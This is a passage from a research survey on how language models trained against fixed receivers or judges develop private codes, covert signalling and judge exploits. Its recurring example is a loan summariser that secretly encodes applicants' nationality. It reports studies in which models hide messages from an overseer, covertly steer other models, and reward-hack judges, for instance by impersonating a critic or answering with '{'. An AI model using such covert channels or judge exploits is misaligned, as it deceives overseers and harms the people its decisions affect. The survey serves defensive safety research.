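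They tested this by measuring the listener's entropy, which for three images ranges from 0 bits, when the listener is certain, to 1.58 bits, when it gives all three equal probability. The listener received real captions, in which every token belonged to the task, messages from a better-trained speaker, in which 52% of tokens did, and messages from a speaker trained with one listener, in which no tokens did. An ideal listener would have zero entropy on the captions and maximum entropy on the messages with no task tokens, but a single listener had very low entropy on both. This is a harsh test, because the speaker that produced the messages with no task tokens had learned to make a single listener confident. Random gibberish might have made the listener less confident.

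The remedy was to train the speaker against the average of n separately trained listeners,

L(t | u) = (1/n) Σⱼ Lⱼ(t | u),

which replaces the single listener in the loss. Suppose that a nonsense message makes one of 30 listeners certain of the target and leaves the other 29 guessing. The average probability is then (1 + 29/3)/30, or about 0.36, barely more than an empty message would get. A caption that makes every listener 90% confident scores 0.9. Training therefore favours wordings on which the listeners agree.

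The researchers compared ensembles of 10, 20 and 30 listeners with a single listener. As the ensemble grew, the gap between training listeners and held-out listeners closed. With 30 listeners, 48% of the speaker's tokens belonged to the task, up from 1%, but the messages were still poor English and often repeated task words. The held-out listeners were made the same way as those in the ensemble, so the test would not detect an encoding that exploited a flaw common to all such listeners.

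Using dropout to imitate several listeners takes less computation than training them separately, but it failed. Dropout switches off a random part of a network, so running one listener 30 times with different parts missing gives 30 slightly different outputs. These outputs stayed confident about nonsense, and more runs did not close the gap. Raising the dropout rate from 10% to 20% or 30% made no difference, probably because the thinned copies share the same weights and so make mostly the same errors. An investigator who wants independent receivers should train them separately, or at least choose models that someone else trained separately.

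### Fixed and jointly trained listeners, with people as the test

Lazaridou and colleagues had already compared a listener that learns alongside the speaker with one that stays fixed, and had also tested their speakers on people. In their game, the listener chooses between two cartoon scenes, so guessing succeeds half the time. They trained the fixed listener on human-written captions, picking for each target the caption that shared the fewest words with captions of the other scene. The speaker received a reward of 1 if the listener chose correctly and −1 otherwise, but no gradients from the listener.

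The table covers four speakers that start from, or learn alongside, an image-captioning model. In fine-tuning, the reward changes the captioning model, subject to a KL penalty. In mixed training, the speaker learns captioning and the game at the same time. The two rerankers leave the captioning model unchanged, draw 20 captions from it and learn which one to send. The second reranker chooses using its own estimate of what the listener will pick. All figures are for the harder pairs of scenes.

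| Speaker | Trained jointly: own listener | Trained jointly: fixed listener | Trained jointly: people | Trained with fixed listener: same listener | Trained with fixed listener: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with KL penalty | 79% | 77% | 69% | 81% | 75% |
| Mixed training | 94% | 71% | 71% | 80% | 68% |
| Reranker | 92% | 81% | 81% | 93% | 86% |
| Reranker with listener estimate | 83% | 84% | 86% | 88% | 87% |

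Mixed training with a learning listener produced the largest gap in the table, with 94% accuracy with its partner and 71% with people. A speaker that learned from scratch with its partner, without any captions, did even worse with people, scoring 50% with them and 98% with its partner. For speakers trained jointly with another listener, the fixed listener served as a held-out receiver, and its accuracy was within two points of people's for three of the four speakers. That supports using a held-out model where human testing would be too expensive, though the fourth speaker did eight points worse with people than with the fixed listener.

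Training with the fixed listener roughly halved the gap for the first three speakers, from 10, 23 and 11 points to 6, 12 and 7. The listener could no longer adapt to the speaker, but the speaker could still adapt to the listener. This is clearest with the first reranker. On human-written captions selected by a simple rule, the fixed listener scored 82% and people scored 87%. On the reranker's captions, the listener scored 93% and people scored 86%. Some of the reranker's success probably came from caption features that helped the listener but not people.

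Lazaridou and colleagues measured their three kinds of drift separately. For structural drift, they computed the log probability of messages under a language model trained on English. It averaged −8.6 for the plain captioning model, −11.8 after fine-tuning with a KL penalty and −442 after fine-tuning without one. For semantic drift, they used a second model that also sees the target image. They had no automatic measure of pragmatic drift, so they estimated it by how much better the speaker did with its partner than with people.

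One experiment tested whether pragmatic drift can occur alone by having a reranker choose only among human-written captions of the target, so every message was fluent and true. When both players' image networks were fixed and only the reranker and the rest of the listener learned, the partner scored 88% and people scored 92%. The scores were 92% and 90% when the speaker's image network could also change, and 96% and 88% when both image networks could. The "Mike has a hat" message came from this kind of speaker. These captions would pass a check for fluency or accuracy, and a perfect paraphrase would preserve the choice among them, so the convention could use the meaning channel. However, the listener was learning throughout, so the result may not carry over to a fixed one.

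### Separating private gains from differences between receivers

A drop in accuracy with a held-out receiver may only mean that this receiver is worse at the task. An investigator can allow for that by also giving both receivers messages from the sender as it was before training. If A is the training receiver and B the held-out one, the part of the improvement that did not carry over is

(A after − A before) − (B after − B before).

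Lazaridou and colleagues tested their first reranker with the fixed listener and with people. Captions sampled from the untrained speaker scored 77% with both. After training, the scores were 93% with the fixed listener and 86% with people, so 7 of the 16 points gained with the fixed listener did not carry over. That 7-point gap is uncertain by a few points, since each human score in their main comparison is based on 400 judgements.

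A positive difference can arise without a hidden code. For example, if a receiver handles long sentences badly, a sender that learns to write short ones will help it more than it helps other receivers. A difference of zero does not rule out a code either, because a public code works with both receivers. In the loan pipeline, the investigator should compare acceptance rates rather than total accuracy, measuring how much more often each receiver accepts Welsh applicants than English ones with the same finances, before and after the sender's training. If that gap grows with both receivers, the sender may have learned a public code, and if it grows only with the lender's model, the code is private.

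### Language models as fixed listeners

The networks in these experiments were tiny by current standards and were trained on only one game. In later experiments with pretrained models, more of the wording also worked with other readers.

Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, trained a speaker, the 60-million-parameter language model T5-small, to summarise passages for a listener, a frozen question-answering model. The listener received a question and the summary but not the passage, and the speaker was rewarded for the overlap between the listener's answer and the correct one. Without a length penalty, the summaries grew from about 50% to over 70% of the passage's length as the speaker copied more of it. A strong length penalty produced telegraphic text with few function words such as "the" and "of". The speaker could drop these words with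 little loss of reward, since removing them from the original passages barely reduced the listener's accuracy. When the penalty instead grew with the summary's improbability under the listener model, the grammar changed much less. The reward improved only for speakers that started from a pretrained model, while those trained largely from scratch ended up producing nonsense. Stöpler and colleagues did not test a held-out listener, so their results show how the summaries drifted but not how well other listeners would understand them.

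Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, came closer to repeating Wang and colleagues' test on modern models. Their speaker was Molmo-7B, a model that handles images and text, and one of their fixed listeners was an unchanged copy of it. The speaker described an object in a photograph, and the listener pointed to the location it inferred from the description. Wright and Suhr trained the speakers for 1,000 steps with a KL penalty, then tried them on Qwen2.5-VL, a model from another developer, and on 586 people. They counted a description as successful if at least two of three people clicked on the object.

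| What training rewarded | Words per description | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original speaker) | 15.4 | 75.2% |
| A correct final guess | 18.1 | 86.0% |
| Each word that moved the guess closer | 4.4 | 73.9% |
| The words up to the first correct guess | 2.0 | 66.8% |
| Human-written descriptions | 3.4 | 92.5% |

Rewarding only the final guess improved success with people by almost 11 points, so a large pretrained speaker can learn from a single fixed listener, a copy of itself, without developing a private language. But the results for very short descriptions are less reassuring. Wright and Suhr score each speaker by combining accuracy and length, and one can work out from those scores that Qwen understood the two-word descriptions about as well as the original fifteen-word ones, while people did more than eight points worse. The 4.4-word speaker did slightly better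 than the original with Qwen and slightly worse with people, which Wright and Suhr attribute to some behaviour that people find harder to understand. This looks like a mild code that models share but people don't fully understand. However, people heard the descriptions in a synthetic voice, and models may be better at guessing which objects a dataset tends to pick, either of which could explain some of the gap.

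Advisors trained with one model can also be tested on others. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, advisors trained with a small model could advise much larger ones without more training. *AdviSD* (2026) trains advisors for frozen models such as Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and also tries them on a model from a different family. Its advisors beat ones trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, by 3.1 percentage points in both directions of cross-family transfer. But the paper concludes that transfer does not replace training with the model that will receive the advice. Some of the benefit therefore depends on the receiver, though this could be because the advisor has learned that model's typical mistakes rather than its quirks of wording.

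### Nonsense that steers a language model

Unlike these studies, research on prompt optimisation looks for the wording with the greatest effect on a frozen model, whatever that wording looks like. *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to train a small network to write prompts of two or five tokens for a frozen model, using the frozen model's outputs and not its gradients. With five-token prompts, RoBERTa-large averaged 75.8% on seven text-classification tasks, against 68.6% with hand-written prompts. The best prompts were often gibberish, such as "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either", which makes a model change the sentiment of a sentence. When the researchers restricted the network to fluent prompts, a score for how well the rewritten sentence preserved the original's content fell from 72.1 to 52.4. A sender under no pressure to write normally may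 therefore get better results by writing unnaturally.

The gibberish prompts often worked on other models, unlike the messages of Wang and colleagues' speaker. On a two-way sentiment task, prompts trained for GPT-2-large scored 88.1% with that model and 87.8% with RoBERTa-large, but only 65.5% with distilGPT-2, a much smaller model in the GPT-2 family. Prompts trained on small models generally still worked on larger ones, while those trained on large models often worked much less well on smaller ones. The result of a held-out receiver test can thus depend on the receiver chosen, and a weak receiver may make a public encoding look private.

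The classification tasks used the same prompt for every input. The prompt changed how the frozen model handled the task, but because it never varied, it carried no payload and was not a code. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) likewise reports unintelligible prompts that have nearly the same effect as a given readable prompt, and these too transfer between models.

*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) goes further by testing strings that carry information about a particular input. It used a gradient-based search to turn a readable passage into a noisy string that several models could translate back. Other models then answered questions from the string instead of the passage, recovering 82.0% of their original accuracy on one set of questions and 61.6% on a set of mathematical problems. Language models can therefore extract facts from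 text that people can't read, and different models can decode the same string. The strings transferred between models partly because the search selected ones that several models understood, and any monitor would notice text this strange. The experiment shows that receivers can decode such strings, but not that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would find them.

### Seeded iterated learning

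Ensembles work on the receiver's side. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, change how the sender learns, by repeatedly passing its language to a copy that gets only a short time to learn it. Their main test is a translation game in which a sender turns French into English and a receiver turns the English into German. The reward depends only on the German, so the English is free to drift. Both models start out trained on ordinary translations, and each round has five steps:

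1. Copy the current sender and receiver, the "students", to make a pair of "teachers".
2. Train the teachers together on the task, for 4,000 steps in the translation game.
3. Have the teacher sender write English for a set of French sentences, always taking the most probable next word.
4. Train the student sender to imitate that English, for only 200 steps.
5. Train the student receiver on the student sender's messages for 300 steps, and start the next round.

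The idea is that regular language is easier to learn than teachers' odd habits, so a student with little training time learns the language but misses many of the habits. Starting from the previous student instead of an untrained model preserves both the original English and the progress on the task. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations.

| Training | German | English |
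|---|---|---|
| None beyond ordinary translation | 15.7 | 29.4 |
| Only the receiver learns | 22.0 | 29.4 |
| Both learn from the task | 27.1 | 14.5 |
| Both learn from the task and from the original translations | 27.4 | 29.7 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.3 | 29.4 |

Ordinary joint training improved the German and halved the English score. Seeded iterated learning improved the German slightly more and left the English score unchanged. Joint training that also continued on the original translations did almost as well, but the researchers had to balance the two objectives. A low weight on the translations let the English drift, and a high weight lowered the German score by several points. In most rounds, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to its teacher's, as the idea predicts. When the researchers stopped the rounds early and went back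 to joint training, the drift returned.

The receiver learned throughout, so the experiment doesn't test a fixed one. A developer with a fixed receiver could leave out the receiver's training and keep the rest. But the method filters out irregular language, so it would probably not remove the kind of code in the loan example. Writing "steady" for Welsh applicants and "stable" for English ones is a simple, regular habit that a student could pick up quickly. The third step might strengthen the habit, because it always takes the most probable word. If the teacher writes "steady" for 55% of Welsh applicants in a given context, the student's examples would use "steady" for all Welsh applicants in that context.

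### Tandem training

*Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) has the model in training, the "senior", write text together with a frozen and usually weaker model, the "junior". Both receive the same problem and work on a single solution. A coin flip decides which model writes each new word, and both continue from the shared text. A program then checks the final answer. If it is correct, training makes the senior more likely to produce the whole text. The senior can't predict when the junior will take over, so it does best by writing text that the junior can continue at any point without making a mistake.

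The researchers tested this on school mathematics problems with two versions of Llama-2-7b. The senior had learned from worked solutions that repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets, a notation the junior does not use. The senior used the notation in 99% of its answers at first and stopped using it entirely within 20 updates. Its accuracy when working alone fell from 39% to 33%, compared with 24% for the junior. In a control run with the same reinforcement learning but no junior, the notation stayed at 99%, so the junior's participation had caused the change. Accuracy also fell in a longer control run, from 40% to 34%, and the researchers attribute the loss mainly to their simple learning method, which discards failed attempts. The loss was smaller in variants that also learned from failures and gave less weight to the junior's words. In other runs the junior wrote German, French,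 Bulgarian or Serbian, and the senior switched from English to the junior's language within 80 updates.

Tandem training gives the senior no reason to drop a code that does not disturb the junior. In the earlier example with "employment" and "job", suppose the junior ignores the coin and writes the crucial word half the time. The code then raises the sender's success rate from 50% to 56% instead of 62%, which halves the incentive but does not remove it. After training, the senior writes alone and can use the code in full. Tandem training should work better against codes that need several words in a set pattern, because the junior would keep breaking the pattern. Tandem training would also fail if the junior read the payload and favoured the same words as the senior. West and colleagues themselves warn that private codes might emerge if both models learned, and suggest extra constraints for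 that case.

Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied the method to competition mathematics with a more recent model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The junior was a frozen copy of the senior from before training, and only the senior's own words contributed to its updates. They kept the coin flip at word boundaries. If handoffs came at the ends of sentences, the senior could avoid them by writing fewer, longer sentences, and handoffs inside words would break up the text. In the test, the two models took turns writing whole reasoning steps. The scores are the percentage of problems solved in at least one of four attempts.

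| Training | Senior alone | Senior with junior | Share of solo score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.6 | 52.4 | 94.3% |
| GRPO with weak KL penalty (0.001) | 55.2 | 52.1 | 94.3% |
| GRPO with strong KL penalty (0.1) | 50.2 | 49.2 | 98.0% |
| Tandem training | 54.9 | 54.7 | 99.8% |

The KL penalty pulled the senior towards the same model that served as the junior, so comparing it with tandem training separates the effect of being close to the junior from the effect of practice in working with it. The weak penalty did not improve cooperation, and the strong one lowered ability by about five points. Tandem training kept nearly all the ability, and performance barely dropped in the handoffs. The tandem-trained senior's reasoning was also 8.6% less surprising per token to the junior than the GRPO senior's. Tandem training took longer, at 9.4 hours compared with 7.8.

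Jiao and colleagues caution that successful handoffs do not prove that the junior understands the senior, since the junior may correct errors or solve part of the problem independently. In this comparison the senior also works with the same model it trained with, as Wang and colleagues' speaker did when it scored 94%. Jiao and colleagues propose training the senior with a varied pool of juniors. Testing it with a junior outside that pool would show whether its text had become easier to follow in general or only for the juniors it trained with.

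## How likeness between sender and receiver affects a code

Choosing a receiver from a different model family than the sender is a weak safeguard against hidden codes. A lender might do this by taking its summariser and its decision model from different developers, on the theory that unrelated models share fewer quirks. There is some evidence for this, since models that have to guess each other's codes do much better with copies of themselves than with models from other families. But mixed pairs can also communicate well once they have an explanation of the code or feedback on their attempts, and a sender in training gets feedback all the time.

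Two models can be alike because they have identical weights, come from the same developer's model family, or just share a design. A shared design is not enough for a new listener to understand a code. Wang and colleagues' held-out listeners had the same design as the training listener, but they did little better than chance with the large vocabulary. Most experiments on language models compare exact copies with models from other developers and leave out the cases in between.

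### Guessing a partner's code

In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) ran reference games with GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL-72B and Pixtral-12B, three models from different developers that handle both images and text. They prompted the models without training them or giving them feedback. The sender saw ten images, invented a code meant to baffle an uninformed reader, and used it to describe one of them. The receiver saw the same images in a different order and had to pick the one described, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

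In one condition, the receiver was given the sender's code. In another, it had to devise its own code from the same images and use that to interpret the message. An overseer, always the same model as the receiver, read the message as ordinary language. The table averages the results over flags, photographs and computer-generated scenes, with 300 rounds for each pairing and image set.

| Sender and receiver | Receiver has the sender's code | Receiver devises its own code | Overseer |
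|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 71.1% | 55.7% | 26.0% |
| Different models | 60.2% | 22.5% | 20.5% |

A receiver that devised its own code more than doubled the overseer's accuracy when the sender was a copy of itself, but gained almost nothing when the sender was a different model. Giving the receiver the code then added 38 points when the two models differed and 15 when they were the same. Models from different families could use each other's codes fairly well, but couldn't work them out on their own.

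The matched pairs may not have been working out each other's codes either, since two copies of a model that see the same images and similar instructions may simply write similar codes. Pixtral's results are also odd, because on photographs it scored between 12% and 17% with a copy of itself when both used plain English, but 71% when both devised codes. Writing out a code for all ten images may have helped it with the task itself, in which case some of its score is unrelated to secrecy.

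The deciding model in the loan pipeline is more like the overseer than the receiver, because nobody tells it that a code exists. Likeness to the sender mattered less for these unaware readers. GPT-4o picked the right image 42% of the time from its own descriptions and 28% from those of the other two models. For Qwen both figures were 21%, and for Pixtral they were 15% and 13%. Only GPT-4o, then, had a clear advantage in reading its own covert messages without knowing about the code. Fifteen human participants identified 31% of flags from GPT-4o's covert descriptions, compared with 53% for an unaware GPT-4o. With plain descriptions the figures were closer, at 85% and 97%.

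*For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026) gives newer models a similar text-only task, again using prompts without training. The sender receives two words, is told which is the target, and describes each. A separate copy of the same model, which is given the rules but none of the sender's working, must name the target. The researchers ran every pair twice, making each word the target once, and counted a success only if the receiver was right both times. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs, and a receiver that always chose the same word in a pair would never succeed.

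When the sender could write anything, five of seven models succeeded on more than 90% of 300 pairs, often because the sender stated the answer. The researchers then told the sender that an outside reader would look for signals. They used GPT-4o-mini as that reader and counted any description it flagged as a failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro still succeeded on 91.7% of pairs and Gemini 3 Flash on 64.0%, but the other five models succeeded on only 4.7% to 38.7%, so sharing every weight did not guarantee a usable code. Some of these scores understate what the models can do, because the researchers capped the length of the sender's output, including its reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Pro often reached the cap while still reasoning about how to hide its signal.

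Shirnin and Kudelya also mixed three models, using 30 pairs of words. The table gives the success rates after the outside reader's check.

| Sender | Gemini 3.1 Pro as receiver | gpt-oss-120b as receiver | Qwen 3.6 Plus as receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 70% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83% | – | 67% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 60% | 40% | – |

Mixed pairs of models averaged 62%, well above chance, so much of the signalling carried over between families. Matched pairs scored 100% because the researchers kept only word pairs on which all three models had already succeeded with their own copies. Across all 300 word pairs, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 3.6 Plus succeeded with their own copies less than 40% of the time. The fall from 100% to 62% therefore probably overstates the effect of changing families. With only 30 word pairs, each figure is uncertain, and 40% is hard to distinguish from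 chance.

The receiver did not need to share the sender's aim. On the same 30 pairs, the researchers told Gemini 3.1 Pro to steer its copy towards the wrong word without being noticed, and did not change the receiver's instructions. Gemini succeeded every time, while gpt-oss-120b did no better than chance.

### When the message is in the text and the receiver misses it

A mixed pair can fail because the sender did not encode the information in the text or because the receiver did not decode it. Only the second kind of failure is evidence about the choice of receiver. Shirnin and Kudelya selected words for which each sender could write descriptions that its own copy understood, so when a different receiver failed on those words, the problem was more likely to be in decoding.

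Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, separate the two kinds of failure. They prompted Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash to hide short messages in ordinary answers, using a rule that the decoder also knew. Each model wrote 2,400 texts and tried to decode its own. A program that used no language model also tried to reconstruct each message. In 168 texts, the program found the message but the model missed it. In 946 others, the model recovered the message although the program found no sign of it, so a negative result from such a program does not show that a text contains no hidden message.

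The researchers then gave the same texts to all three models. In one set of 158 texts, all but five written by Gemini, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT recovered 19 and Claude recovered one. Gemini may have done far better because it was reading mostly its own texts, or because it is better at decoding that kind of text. The other models wrote too few such texts to show which. When Claude or GPT had written the texts, there was little sign that the sender's own model had an advantage. GPT recovered 43 of the 45 messages that Claude had hidden, and Claude recovered 41. Claude recovered 26 of the 27 that GPT had hidden, and GPT recovered all 27.

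Instructions on how to extract the message closed much of the gap on Gemini's texts. On a sample of 72, they raised Claude's recoveries from 5 to 57 and GPT's from 16 to 30. A lender could therefore change which codes the receiver responds to by rewriting its instructions, without changing its weights.

A receiver may also recover a hidden message partly by guessing. When Tailor and colleagues altered one character of the hidden message in 58 texts that Gemini had decoded correctly, Gemini returned the original message in 44 cases and the altered one in only four. When they replaced the whole message, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases, so it was reading the texts. But it also seems to have corrected what it read towards a more plausible phrase. Models with similar training may find similar phrases plausible, so a matched pair could appear to pass more information through the text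 than it does.

### Unrelated models can learn a code from feedback

The models in these games had one attempt at guessing what a partner would understand, whereas a sender in training makes thousands of attempts and gets feedback on each. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya, 2026) tested how feedback affects communication between two models from different developers, with GLM-5 as the sender and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the receiver.

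The sender had to convey a short string of letters using only two symbols that had no agreed meaning, and the receiver had to find the string in a list. Apart from the message, the only information they shared in each round was whether the receiver had chosen correctly. Both models' weights stayed fixed, but a third model, Claude Opus 4.8, rewrote each player's instructions from time to time after reading that player's own record of successes and failures.

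In the easier game, the list had eight entries. With a budget of 1,200 rounds, the pair succeeded on 90.6% of strings not used in the optimization, up from 33.3% with the original instructions. A receiver that knew no code but noticed repeated patterns in the messages could reach 58.9%, so the pair had clearly learned more than how to spot repetition.

The harder game had 20 entries and a shorter message. The same procedure reached only 11.2% on it, against a baseline of 5.6%. The researchers then penalised the sender for using one message for two strings, let the receiver see its past successes for longer, and optimized the sender before the receiver. The sender settled on a usable code in four of seven attempts. With a settled sender, the receiver learned the whole code in one of ten runs, reaching 87.8%, while the other nine runs averaged 14.1%. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the receiver's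 instructions instead, all four runs succeeded, averaging 87.3%.

In the easier game and in the one successful run of ten, the players may have agreed on a code only because Claude Opus wrote the instructions for both. That doesn't explain the four runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, in which different models wrote the two sets of instructions. Those two models may favour some of the same conventions, but the sender and receiver did not need the same weights to agree on a code.

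The experiment is less informative about a receiver that stays fixed, because the receiver's instructions changed as it learned. Anand and colleagues do report that the pair averaged 9.8% after the four successful attempts to optimize the sender, while the receiver still had its original instructions. The receiver could use such a code, since giving it the sender's rule raised its accuracy from 6.0% to 96.8%. But it couldn't otherwise know the rule, and it had no existing reaction to the symbols that the sender could exploit. A loan summariser writes in English, to which a deciding model has many existing reactions, so the 9.8% shouldn't reassure a lender much.

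Reversing the roles might have shown whether the direction matters, but in two attempts DeepSeek-V4-Flash never settled on a code as the sender.

### Influence through ordinary prose

*Covert Influence Between Language Models* (Shah, Chooi and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly a model with fixed weights reacts to ordinary prose. Gemma 4 31B wrote 100 neutral system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before a user's question. Separately, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 100 two-option questions. For each question, the researchers discarded any prompt that a third model flagged as biased in any of three checks. An unchanged copy of Gemma then answered the question with each remaining prompt.

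The researchers looked at options that Gemma chose less than half the time with its starting prompt, and 3% of the time on average. Adding a randomly chosen prompt that passed the checks raised this average to 15%, and adding the most effective one raised it to 58%. In one case, Gemma had to recommend either Amazon's or Google's cloud service. It recommended Google's in none of 25 answers at first, but in all 25 after the researchers added a prompt that described a warm, empathetic counsellor who favours growth and innovation. The prompt didn't mention either company.

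The 58% is an upper bound because the researchers picked the best of about 60 prompts for each question after seeing the results. When they instead chose prompts using the probabilities Gemma gave the two options, without collecting its answers, the figure was 45%. Training could do a similar search by rewarding whatever wording worked. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3.6-27B, the most effective prompts raised the average from 11% to 55%.

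In both cases the receiver read prompts from a copy of itself, so these figures do not show whether likeness helped. Shah and colleagues conclude that influence on a fixed model usually works through framing, word choice and emphasis, which a person can often recognise afterwards. If so, much of it should work on other models too. For example, a model from another developer would probably also lean towards the more innovative-sounding option after reading a prompt that praises innovation.

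A second experiment did compare receivers. The researchers told a model to love a codeword and then write a system prompt for a general assistant without mentioning anything related to the word. A copy of the model and several other models read the prompt, and each chose among four codewords. The test used 40 codewords and nine models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, and each model wrote 20 prompts per codeword. It involved no training and no feedback from the receivers.

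Some prompts affected the sender's own copy far more than they affected other models. One of Gemini 3 Flash's prompts for "duty" raised its copy's choice of the word by 95 percentage points and barely changed how often the others chose it. For 90% of codewords, at least one model's copy consistently responded more than most of the other models did. This criterion is lenient because any of nine models could meet it for each codeword. If likeness made no difference, a given copy would still respond more than most other models about half the time, although requiring consistency makes the test somewhat stricter. The experiment shows that private influence can occur between copies with fixed weights, but it can't be used to reliably estimate how common that influence is.

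### Why subliminal learning is a different case

The best-known evidence that models influence closely related models comes from *subliminal learning*, in which the receiver's weights do change. A teacher model told to love cats writes lists of numbers, and a student model trained on those lists starts to name the cat as its favourite animal. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), students trained on 25,800 such lists named the cat 87% of the time when training could make only a very restricted kind of change to their weights, and 3% when it could change all the weights freely.

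Number lists from a Qwen teacher had a much larger effect on a Qwen student (57% to 80%) than on a Llama student (only a few percent). One explanation Feng and colleagues discuss is that training on the lists changes the student internally in a way that approximates the teacher's instruction. A fixed receiver is not trained, so this result is not evidence that a fixed receiver is riskier when it is a copy of the sender.

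Feng and colleagues also found that penalties which hold the student close to its starting point often strengthen the effect. These penalties apply to the training of the model that receives the text, so the finding is consistent with the limit that a KL penalty on the sender places on what a message can carry.

The distinction would matter to a lender who later retrained the receiver on logged summaries, and the lender could not count on a different model family to prevent the transfer. Shah and colleagues tried to pass preferences from Qwen 2.5 7B to the smaller Qwen 2.5 3B, using either ordinary prose or numbers as training data. Selecting the samples that their scoring method rated most influential increased the effect of the prose, but the numbers still had no effect. They treat the result for numbers as inconclusive, because numbers may not work between those two models at all. Prose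 also carried preferences from a Gemma teacher to an OLMo student, which comes from a different developer. Because summaries are prose, the weak transfer of number lists between families is a poor basis for predicting what summaries might pass on.

### Choosing a receiver

If two candidate receivers are equally good, a developer has a modest reason to choose the one less like the sender. That receiver is less likely to respond to a code the sender already has before training, such as one that copies of the sender would guess. Training may also take longer to find a code that works on it, because fewer of the sender's early messages would happen to influence it, though nobody has measured this.

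During training, the sender can learn by trial and error what influences the receiver, even if the two models are not alike. Deng and colleagues' small network learned to steer frozen models this way. Choosing a receiver from another model family also doesn't prevent a public code, such as a doubtful tone for English applicants. If that receiver also understands text less well, a drop in hidden communication may come with a drop in the quality of its decisions. The model from the other family may be more useful as a held-out receiver for detecting private codes.

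None of these experiments trained a sender's weights against a fixed receiver, and the studies that did tested the trained sender's messages on only a few other readers. A fuller experiment would train one sender until it reliably passed a payload to a fixed receiver, then give the same messages to many other fixed receivers. These should include a copy of the sender from before training, larger and smaller models from its family, and models of similar ability from several other families. Using identical messages would rule out differences in encoding, and comparing each receiver's results with its results on messages from the untrained sender would help account for differences in ability.

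The experiment would also need a second version in which the sender trains with an unrelated receiver. If the sender trained only with a copy of itself and the code worked best on the sender's relatives, researchers could not tell whether this was because the relatives resembled the sender or because they resembled the training receiver.

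## When the fixed receiver is the judge that sets the reward

In many training runs, the receiver's verdict is the sender's reward. A developer who has no program to check answers asks a frozen language model to judge whether each answer is correct or well written. The sender gets a higher reward for any feature that the judge mistakes for quality. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not.

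If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, whatever the payload, the sender does best by sending the message the judge is most likely to accept, which may be the same message every time. For example, some judges accept a lone "{" as the answer to a mathematics problem. A sender that always writes "{" conveys no information.

A judge exploit and a hidden code both depend on an overlooked feature that already influences a fixed model before training begins. But an exploit needs no payload beyond "accept this", so comparing messages with a payload, as one would compare words with coin flips, will not reveal it. The investigator needs to know independently which answers are correct. A KL penalty limits how much information messages can carry, but this does not prevent exploits because they don't need to carry any, although the penalty does heavily penalize a string as improbable as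 "{". In the loan pipeline, the sender could learn both an exploit, such as a phrasing that lowers the monitor's rating of every summary, and a code, such as a tone that varies with nationality.

How far a judge can be wrong depends partly on the sender. Suppose a share s of the sender's answers are correct, and the judge accepts a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones. As Zhou (2026) sets out in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, the judge's acceptance rate exceeds the true accuracy by

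(1 − s)f − s(1 − t),

which is at most 1 − s. A sender that is right 90% of the time can inflate its score by no more than 10 points, and one that is right 20% of the time by up to 80. Zhou trained a small model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems, in a format that suppressed its reasoning. Its acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed near 20%, so the gap of 74 points was close to the maximum.

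### Judge capability and the gap between sender and judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics, with rewards set by a frozen, weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the model's solutions contained commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, the model exploited it sooner.

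Weakening a judge makes it worse both in absolute terms and relative to the sender, so this result does not show which matters. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate the two by pairing senders and judges of different strengths. The senders were versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of a set of school mathematics problems before the main training. Four main judges, all at least as large as either sender, each trained both senders. Three further judges trained only the smaller sender and one trained only the larger, for 12 pairings and 42 runs. Each judge was given a problem and a solution but not the correct answer. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the solution was right, with no KL penalty.

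Wang measured exploitation by the wrong answers that the judge accepted. For each pairing, he set the acceptance threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers. If it then accepted a share f₀ of wrong answers at the start and f later, the fooled fraction is

h = (f − f₀) / (1 − f₀).

With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the smaller sender, training raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 26.5% to 86%, about 80% of the way to accepting all of them. The table gives the results for the smaller sender. The second column shows the judge's initial AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

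| Judge | AUC at the start | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 0.37 |
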